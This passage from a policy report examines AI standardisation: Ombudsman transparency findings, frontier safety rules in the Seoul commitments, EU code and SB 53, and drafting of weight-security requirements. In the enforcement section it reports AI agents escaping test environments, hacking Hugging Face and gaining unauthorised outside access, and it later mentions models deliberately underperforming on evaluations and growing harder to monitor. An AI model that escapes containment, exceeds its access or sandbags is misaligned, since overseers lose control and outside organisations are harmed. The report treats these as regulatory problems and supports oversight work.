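The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not fully satisfied either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to make standards bodies more open.

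European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration, and her office announced the outcome two days later. According to the Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

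The Ombudsman cleared only the Commission. She investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so she did not rule on whether companies had too much influence over JTC 21's drafts. Her suggestions are not binding on the Commission.

The proposed regulation could achieve part of what the complaint sought. It would require standards bodies to publish a list of all stakeholders who helped develop each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation. But the Parliament and Council still have to agree on the proposal, and the current request for AI Act standards expires in February 2027, so the rule will probably come too late for most of that work.

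### Do companies weaken the text?

To show that a company weakened a standard, a critic would need an early draft with a firm provision, the company's objection to it, and a later draft with a weaker version. No such case is documented for the UK code, EN 304 223 or the AI Act standards. The closest is the UK code's red teaming provision, but DSIT removed it before any standards committee saw the text and did not identify who had objected.

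There is also evidence that companies don't always weaken standards. ETSI has many corporate members, yet it made its standard for connected devices much stricter, and JTC 21 made EN 18286 firmer than ISO/IEC 42001. Vague wording can also have other causes. NIST, for example, made its testing draft more general before any committee saw it.

However, the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that companies have done nothing of the kind, because the documents that could reveal one are confidential. Even a full record of comments might not show whether they had, because comments reach JTC 21 through national bodies, and a change proposed by a single company could be recorded as Germany's. The list of participants in the proposed regulation would show who was involved, but not what each of them asked for.

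Companies differ in how specific they want standards to be. A large developer with its own testing methods has reason to prefer a broad duty that lets it keep using those methods. A small developer may want a precise list so that it knows when it has done enough. Certification firms need requirements they can check. Some respondents to the UK consultation asked for more detail, though DSIT did not say how many were companies.

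The usual reply to the charge of capture is that people who build AI systems know what is feasible. The Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the standards. DSIT's draft duty to validate public training data supports this point, because an experienced developer would have noticed immediately that the duty might be impossible to meet.

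That expertise justifies giving companies a strong voice on whether a test works, what it costs and how easily someone could cheat on it, but not special authority over how much risk other people should bear. A developer can explain how to measure a diagnostic system's error rate, but patients have at least as much right to help decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. A standards committee usually settles both kinds of question in the same meeting, and the participants with the most technical knowledge tend to have the most at stake commercially.

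Critics have proposed moving some of these decisions to other bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the Commission use common specifications to cover safety and fundamental rights concerns that the standards miss, and that a benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Moledo del Río went further and wanted to replace the present system with an accountable body, with balanced representation, that would develop harmonised standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications on AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

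For now, the main outside check is the Commission's review before citation. The Commission uses a checklist to assess whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and can show compliance objectively. A requirement for "appropriate measures against data poisoning" would have trouble passing unless the standard also explained how to judge what was appropriate. After citation, the Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

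The review is better suited to catching vague wording than to settling disputes over values. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. If two definitions of fairness both satisfied the AI Act, JTC 21 would still choose between them.

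## Which frontier safety requirements have reached a standard

No formal standard published so far appears to set requirements for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Voluntary commitments, an EU code of practice and a Californian law do contain such requirements, but no standards body wrote any of these, and the projects that might turn them into standards are at an early stage.

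### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the UK and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for handling severe risks from its models that would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

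That rule on stopping is firmer than any in ISO/IEC 42001, and the UK's AI security code, which left out safety, has no comparable rule. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no authority can penalise a company for breaking its promise.

The commitments changed what companies publish. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, later counted 12 major developers with published frameworks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that government safety institutes were well placed to help develop international standards because they have technical staff and international contacts. It compared three possible groups, made up of the countries that signed a declaration at Seoul, a group built around the US and China, and a global one. None of these has produced a published standard.

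In July 2024 the new UK government also said it would seek to legislate for companies developing the most powerful models, and DSIT cited such plans when it left safety out of the AI security code. The government does not appear to have published a bill since. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but relies on companies agreeing to give it access.

The US federal government also relies on agreements. In slides on AI standards, NIST (2026) lists voluntary agreements that give it access to frontier models before release for national security tests. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls this voluntary document a path towards "a self-regulation standard". No recognised standards body has approved the commitment.

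### Three documents compared

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its closest equivalent to frontier models. According to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Act states the duties broadly, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain how to meet them. The final version came out in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk.

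California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It was the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks. The table leaves out New York's law, the RAISE Act, because it is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

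| Component | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, in force 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Public promise, no penalty | Signing is voluntary, but the duties it explains are law | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Capability thresholds | Companies will set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | Signatories will define measurable risk tiers and justify them | Developer shall describe how it defines and assesses thresholds |
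| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Will assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Will run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks | Shall describe how it assesses capabilities, and publish a summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside testing | Should consider outside results "as appropriate" | Will use qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Shall describe how it uses third parties, and disclose how far they were involved |
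| Safeguards | Will explain how they will choose and apply them | Will apply safeguards robust enough to resist attacks such as jailbreaking | Shall describe how it applies them |
| Incident reporting | No duty | Will send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Shall report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Responsibility within the company | Will assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Will allocate four kinds of responsibility, with resources for each | Shall describe its internal governance |
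| Conditions for stopping | Will not develop or deploy if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable | None; shall describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy |

"Shall describe" is a stronger requirement than it can look, because SB 53 also requires a developer to implement and comply with its framework, so the developer has a legal duty to keep the promises it makes there.

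Suppose a developer's framework rules out any model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. Tests suggest that a new model gives such help, and its safeguards block most but not all of the dangerous requests.

- **Under the Seoul commitments**, the developer should hold the model back unless it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. If it releases the model anyway, the only penalty is bad publicity.
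- **Under the EU code**, the developer may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, and it has to justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning.
- **Under SB 53**, no general rule prevents the release. If the framework says the company will not release such a model, a release breaks the law. If the framework says only that the company will "consider further safeguards", a release probably does not.

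California's approach therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a firm promise creates more legal risk than a loose one. Public criticism may push developers to be more specific, since anyone can read and compare the frameworks. Ziosi expects early choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be, to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

None of the three documents sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Like ISO/IEC 42001, each leaves the threshold to the company, but the EU code also requires the company to use measurable risk tiers and justify them to a regulator.

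Incident reporting changed the most as it became law. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to report incidents, while the code and SB 53 both set deadlines in days or hours. UK law on connected devices developed similarly, with legislators choosing duties that an inspector can check from documents and dates. It is much easier to establish whether a company reported within 15 days than whether its safeguards were good enough.

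The EU code goes furthest in requiring outside testing, but a signatory can skip the testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important if few organisations have the necessary skills and access. It also depends on what "qualified" and "independent" mean, which EN 304 223 leaves open in its own recommendation on testers. The AI Office has held a workshop on the question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

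### What the EU code lost between drafts

The experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025. In the last, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that they had focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying and simplifying the text, and adding essential details. That draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final code has ten. Most of the subjects remained, but some became weaker when the experts merged them.

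**Protection for workers.** The third draft included a separate commitment by signatories not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The final text requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of what indicates one. This dilutes the commitment, because a signatory could argue that it promotes such a culture in other ways. The practical loss is limited because the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

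**Outside assessment.** The third draft committed signatories to obtaining independent external assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before release. The final version requires outside evaluators only for testing the model. The details are in an appendix that signatories also agree to follow, so the duty is narrower but has the same force. An outside tester might find that a model gives dangerous biological advice in 2% of attempts, but the developer alone would decide whether that is acceptable. Under the draft, an outsider would have had more say in that decision.

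The experts had said they would improve the third draft in response to feedback, but their statement does not show who asked for these two changes. As with the UK's AI code, the losses came before any standards committee was involved.

### A code in place of a standard

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that uses neither must show that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta, for example, refused to sign the code when it came out but must still comply with the Act.

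A company gains less from following the code than from following a harmonised standard. The European Commission describes both as practical tools, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. A signatory can cite the code as evidence, but the AI Office can still conclude that the company has not met the Act's requirements.

The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. A model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The article also provides for the Commission to request such standards "as applicable".

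There is no public sign that the Commission has requested a standard for general-purpose models. Its existing request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk AI systems, and the ten subjects it lists do not include the duties on general-purpose models. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, last updated July 2025), a guide, noted that the Commission might later request standards on other parts of the Act. Without a request, no committee can be drafting a harmonised standard for frontier models, although JTC 21 is free to study the subject.

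The Commission cited the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026, almost three and a half years after its first request. At the same pace, a request on frontier models sent in January 2027 would lead to a first citation in mid-2030.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no formal standard for these evaluations exists. The code therefore calls for state-of-the-art methods and leaves companies and evaluators to show that theirs qualify. This allows methods to improve quickly, but two companies can test for the same danger in ways that can't be compared.

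Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published, so a standard that is weaker on outside testing or stopping could replace a firmer code. The Commission checks whether a standard meets the Act before citing it, but this might not prevent the problem because the Act does not require providers to use outside evaluators.

### How California law refers to standards

The California Legislature's *SB 53* is looser about standards than the EU. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill's official digest.

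When the governor signed the bill, the California Governor's Office (2025) summarised this more firmly, as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" them. A developer that has looked at ISO/IEC 42001 and decided to use none of it could probably comply with the statute's wording by explaining that decision, but would have nothing to describe under the summary's wording.

California's law doesn't name any standard, while UK law on connected devices cites particular provisions of one version of EN 303 645. California's general wording will cover any new standard automatically, but it gives inspectors much less to enforce.

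"Industry-consensus best practices" is the broadest of the three categories. A technical report agreed among a few large developers might count, even though national bodies would not have voted on it and consumer groups might not have seen it. Until a frontier standard exists, developers will probably use such reports and general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 for this part of their frameworks.

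Standards may also affect who has to comply. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Technology would advise on the law's scope from 2027, taking into account technological developments, scientific literature, and national and international standards. The legislature would still have to amend the law to change its scope.

### Standards projects under way

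Several projects touch on the subject, but only one has frontier risk as its main purpose.

| Project | What it covers | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594-202x, US national standard | Managing the risks unique to frontier AI | Seeking participants, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Proposal before SC 42, April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation, ethical use and interoperability of large language models | Preliminary work item, January 2026 |
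| NIST zero draft on testing | A general framework for testing AI | Outline |
| EU harmonised standard on general-purpose models | The Act's duties on these models | No known request |
| ETSI standard on frontier safety | None | No known project |

The US project is the closest to a frontier safety standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for the whole risk management process, with advanced cyber security and biological threats as examples. INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, is responsible for the framework. The "202x" in its number is a placeholder for the publication year, which has not been set.

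Industry has taken a leading part. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and was due to chair a session on it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum had been pressing for separate treatment of these models since at least 2025, when its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* asked NIST for detailed guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI, separate from its general text. The request makes technical sense, because a test suited to a fraud detector reveals little about whether a chatbot can help to design a pathogen. The Forum's role also means that companies the standard would cover have been involved from the start. INCITS has invited government, academics and civil society to join, but the invitation does not include pay for their time.

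If INCITS finishes the standard, it would be a national standard, so California's existing law would require every large developer to describe its approach to incorporating it. A developer that wrote the standard's requirements into its own framework would then be legally bound to follow them. This would be an indirect form of hardening that depends on each company's choice.

The text may turn out to be general. ANSI calls it a framework for managing risks, which suggests a standard about a company's processes, like ISO/IEC 42001. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford research memo, already provides a useful starting point by comparing companies' safety frameworks with existing standards.

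Singapore's ISO/IEC proposal on testing generative AI builds on its national testing toolkit and aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). That could help with dangerous-capability evaluations, where comparable results are scarce, but IDM's description does not mention tests for weapons or cyber attacks.

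The project on large language models seems to have moved back to an earlier stage. In December 2025, voting had closed on ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), then a proposal for new work. In January 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as a preliminary work item, the stage for ideas that are not yet ready for drafting. Most likely, the proposal did not win enough support. It combined testing methods, bias, ethics, risk management and interoperability in one document, which would have given delegates many reasons to object.

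### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cyber security, safety and copyright.

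The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two serious incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

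In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine or restriction on a model had been announced by then.

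A legal dispute could limit these powers. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over incidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply to some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, even though signatories of the code have promised to manage risks throughout the model's life.

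SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they govern internal use of their frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. However, developers may not have to report a hack that injures no one, because it may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The code itself also needs interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how companies should divide responsibility for risk. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 of the code because it found the greatest need for clarification there. The measure names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The study analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose,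 compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

The checklist relates to the code much as ETSI's 54-page guide relates to EN 304 223. It can help a company decide who should be able to challenge a release and help the AI Office ask better questions, but it adds no duties to the code. A company could name four responsible people without giving any of them the authority to delay a launch.

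Outsiders have little means of checking what companies report. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Ziosi supports California's approach of trusting companies to design their own practices while government verifies their claims, but concludes that the state also still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

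## How to write a frontier safety requirement that keeps its force

A requirement has force only if a company can fail it. The protection of model weights is a good example of how drafters end up with requirements that companies can't fail, because theft is a familiar security problem and governments have already tried several wordings.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and running it costs far less than training a new one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) compared the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words.

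### Proportionate to what?

Under provision 5.4.2 of DSIT's code, "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or model weights could be confidential. ETSI kept the wording and renumbered the provision 5.2.1-4.2.

The provision uses "shall" but does not specify what the protections should be proportionate to. A developer could compare their cost with what it would lose if a competitor obtained the model, although the public might lose much more if criminals obtained it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, explains why companies underinvest at the highest level of security. Each extra layer of protection costs much more, while benefits such as lower national security risk go to society rather than the company. A developer that honestly weighed only its own costs and benefits would therefore buy too little security.

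Other provisions in the European Standard help by requiring developers to keep an inventory of their assets, identify measures to secure their models, and control attacks through any interface they offer to customers. An auditor could fail a developer that had no inventory. But none of these provisions specifies what kind of attacker the defences must stop, so a developer whose defences would stop only amateurs could argue that it conforms.

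### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines security by the attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, well-funded outside red teams |
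| SL4 | Leading state-level groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, trial attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribing staff. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters became feasible.

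The ratings are a rough average of expert opinion, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

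RAND's ratings also concern a single operation. If 20 criminal groups independently try to steal a model, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A drafter who borrows the phrase "can likely thwart" therefore has to decide whether it covers one attempt or every attempt during the model's life.

RAND called its lists of measures for each level "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and did not specify which level a given model needs.

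### How the EU code named a level and then removed it

The drafting experts did choose a level for the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table traces their choice from the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to the final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | In line with RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | None named; the company sets its own "Security Goal" |
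| State-level attackers | Encouraged to aim for SL4 or above if it expects them | Shall implement SL4 or equivalent if it reasonably foresees them | Covered if the company expects them |
| Specific measures | A list that companies commit to implement | Illustrative examples | Defaults that a company can replace with equally effective ones |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, by an independent party, "as necessary" | Regular, "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
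| Numerical target | Possible target: measures applied to 100% of copies of the weights | None | None |

The third draft, published by the European Commission, kept the goal and loosened the measures. The experts explained in the draft that they were responding to feedback about how prescriptive the measures were. This was a sensible way to generalise the text, because an assessor could still compare a company's defences with SL3. The experts also strengthened the provision on state-level attackers.

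The final code did roughly the opposite. It made the default measures firmer again but let each company choose which attackers to defend against. The measures include encryption with at least 256-bit security and a register of every device that holds unreleased weights. A company that departs from a default measure must achieve the same objective another way and justify this to the AI Office. Its choice of attackers must include "non-state external threats" and insiders, and must take into account what its model can do, so a goal limited to amateurs would be hard to justify. Still, "non-state" covers both a lone hacker and a large criminal syndicate. The code now mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company might compare its measures with.

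The provision on outside reviews was weakened at both stages. First the reviewer no longer needed accreditation. Then a company could avoid the review by showing that its own staff were good enough, though judging that may require an outsider.

The earlier drafts also covered unreleased "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. The detailed measures in the final code focus on the weights. This makes the duty easier to check, because weights are a file and insights are partly in people's heads. But a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such insights and notes that a brief conversation can be enough to give some away.

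### Three versions of a rule on weights

The three provisions below are invented. The judgements about where each would weaken are inferences from how earlier texts fared.

- **General duty:** "Developers shall protect the weights of frontier models with proportionate measures."
- **Named attacker and goal:** "Developers shall protect the unreleased weights of frontier models so that the criminal groups and insiders described in Annex A are unlikely to be able to copy them."
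- **Test and evidence:** "Before training a frontier model, and every year while its weights remain secret, developers shall have an independent team try to steal a decoy file of the same size, using the method in Annex B. Training shall not begin until a full test has ended without a theft. Developers shall keep the team's report and a register of every copy of the weights."

**The general duty** lets an assessor check that the developer has some protections and a reason for thinking them proportionate. It would probably pass through consultation and committee unchanged, as the UK provision did, because it gives nobody much to object to. It would lose its force at the audit, where the assessor would measure the protections against the developer's own view of what is proportionate. If the duty were in a harmonised standard, the European Commission might catch the vagueness earlier, in its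 review.

**The named attacker** gives the assessor grounds to call a defence too weak. If Annex A described SL3 attackers, the assessor could compare the developer's systems with RAND's measures and ask, for example, why there was no programme to detect insider threats. Two assessors could still disagree about whether theft was "unlikely". The EU code lost its reference to SL3 before it reached a standards body, and this version would probably be weakened at the same stage. If it did reach a committee, members might replace Annex A with "relevant threat actors", which would let each developer choose which attackers to consider.

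A precise description of the attacker would make that substitution more obvious. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker for the highest level who has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force, not a formal standard, but it shows that a drafter can specify an attacker by resources as well as by type. SL3 would need separate descriptions for criminals and insiders, because an employee with a password needs hardly any money.

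**The test** leaves the least room for dispute because an assessor can check when it took place, who carried it out, how long it lasted and whether the decoy left the building. A successful theft clearly shows that security failed, but an unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence that it works, because real attackers may have more time and can blackmail staff. Security specialists are already familiar with the idea, as RAND's measures include expert outside red teams at SL3 and attempts to steal the weights at SL4.

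This version would probably lose its test during the government's consultation, as the UK code lost red teaming. If the test survived, a committee could still require it but move Annex B into a guide, and a one-day exercise would then conform. The sentence on when training may begin would be the hardest to keep, because it could delay a product.

The second and third versions work best together. The test team needs a named attacker to know how hard to try, and without a test, the developer can meet the security goal with paperwork alone.

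Some protections take less judgement to check. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An inspector can measure the connection's speed without estimating an attacker's skill.

Even so, this would be a poor universal requirement. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit might make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. A network limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive. The limit is better treated as one accepted way to meet the security goal.

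### When the measurement itself is unsettled

A capability threshold is harder to write because the developer must first establish what the model can do. It can be written in the same three versions, and the judgements about their weak points are again inferences.

A general duty would require safeguards "proportionate to the model's dangerous capabilities". An assessor could check only that the developer had considered such safeguards, so the duty would weaken at the audit. A more specific duty would require listed safeguards once a model gives beginners "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. An assessor could then check whether the developer had tested for that danger and installed the safeguards. But the experts drafting a code would probably let each company define "substantial", much as the EU code lets companies define their own risk tiers.

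The third version would add a test, such as a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who do not. Suppose the safeguards become compulsory when the model raises beginners' success rate on a harmless stand-in task by at least 20 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 20 succeed without the model and 32 succeed with it. The measured rise of 12 points is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, so the true effect could be above it. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 16 points.

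A drafter cannot remove this uncertainty but can decide who bears it. If safeguards apply only when a test shows a rise of at least 20 points, a developer benefits from running a small, inconclusive trial. If they apply unless the test rules out such a rise, that developer has to install them and has a reason to pay for a larger study. The second rule is safer, but some developers would have to restrict harmless models because they could not afford the larger study.

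Even in larger trials, testers may fail to draw out a model's abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform. The EU code therefore requires a safety margin, and asks testers to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. It also suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It does not fix the size of the margin, so an assessor can object to a missing margin more easily than to a small one.

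The number in the third version would probably disappear while experts were still writing a code. The second draft of the EU code suggested several numerical targets for evaluations, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, and its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. Some of the targets were poor, such as having 80% of a company's evaluations at the highest risk tier be state of the art. A company could meet that target by dropping its weaker tests, and would learn less as a result. But a target for half of the evaluations at that tier to have been reproduced would have given an assessor real evidence, and the final code asks for reproducibility without setting a share.

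### Five drafting choices and what they cost

**The law should set the outcome, and the standard should set the method.** A law could require developers to keep weights safe from criminal groups and insiders, and a standard could specify the tests. The committee writing the standard could then change the method but could not drop the aim. However, legislators would have to choose an outcome specific enough to constrain the committee, and correcting a mistake would take another law. The duty may also take effect before the standard exists, which is why the EU postponed parts of its AI Act.

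**A public authority could set the threshold** by deciding which models need SL3 and which need SL4. Companies have useful information about their systems, but RAND warned that one security team's unusual view could have consequences far beyond its organisation. An authority can also consider harm to people outside the company. It would need skilled staff and access to confidential details, though, and a bad choice would affect every developer at once. Companies and politicians would also lobby it.

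**Details that go out of date belong in a dated annex.** Attackers improve even when a standard stays the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers, so measures that stop a criminal group today may not stop a similar group in two years. A committee could update an annex on test methods every year without changing the main text.

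The law or standard then has to specify which edition applies. Under ETSI's rules, a dated reference fixes one version, while an undated reference always refers to the latest. A dated reference can become outdated, as happened with the UK's law on connected devices, but an undated one lets a committee change a company's duties without a new vote on the main text. An authority could approve each edition before it takes effect, though this would cause some delay. Annual changes would suit test methods but not buildings or chips, which take years to design.

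**A requirement should include its test method.** ETSI plans an assessment document, TS 104 216, for EN 304 223. To make it binding, ETSI would have to list it as a normative reference and add a provision such as "Developers shall demonstrate conformity using TS 104 216". Claims of conformity would then be easier to compare, but companies could not conform until ETSI finished the test. Developers might also prepare for the known test and neglect other attacks.

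**A code should fill the gap until the standard is ready.** The EU did this for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply with the law from 2 August 2025, but enforcement started a year later, which gave companies time to work with the AI Office. An interim code can also show which provisions work in practice.

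A weaker standard could later replace the code. A law could prevent this by keeping each provision of the code in force until the standard contained one at least as strict. Lawyers would then argue about what counts as equally strict, companies might have to follow two documents at once, and a bad provision could stay in force too long.

Combined, these choices would divide the rule on model weights as follows:

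| Part of the rule | Document | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights must withstand the attackers named for that class of model | Law | Legislature |
| Which attackers apply to which models | Public decision | Authority |
| Independent theft test, register of copies, no training after a failed test | Standard | Standards body, by vote |
| Length of the test, the team's access and techniques | Dated annex, cited as a requirement | Technical committee, with the authority's approval |

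No single consultation or committee could then remove the whole requirement. But the arrangement needs four bodies to do their jobs on time, and a company might have to read four documents to learn one duty, so it is worth using only for a few severe risks.

### Should standards bodies start now?

Supporters of early standards want a common minimum. RAND argued that, without shared reference points, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. Such differences may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a stolen frontier model could harm others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the EU code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate future global norms. *AI Security Priorities* adds that lasting international work on standards will probably need governments to deal with one another,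 because companies cannot conduct foreign relations.

A minimum requirement helps only if it is high enough. EN 304 223 already sets a common one for weights, which is "proportionate protections". A developer could advertise conformity with a European Standard without revealing whether its defences would stop a criminal group. RAND warned that an organisation can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, and that a prescriptive one can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. One remedy is to require developers to name the attacker in every claim of conformity, for example "tested against SL3 attackers, not against states". Buyers would then be less likely to mistake a minimum for complete protection.

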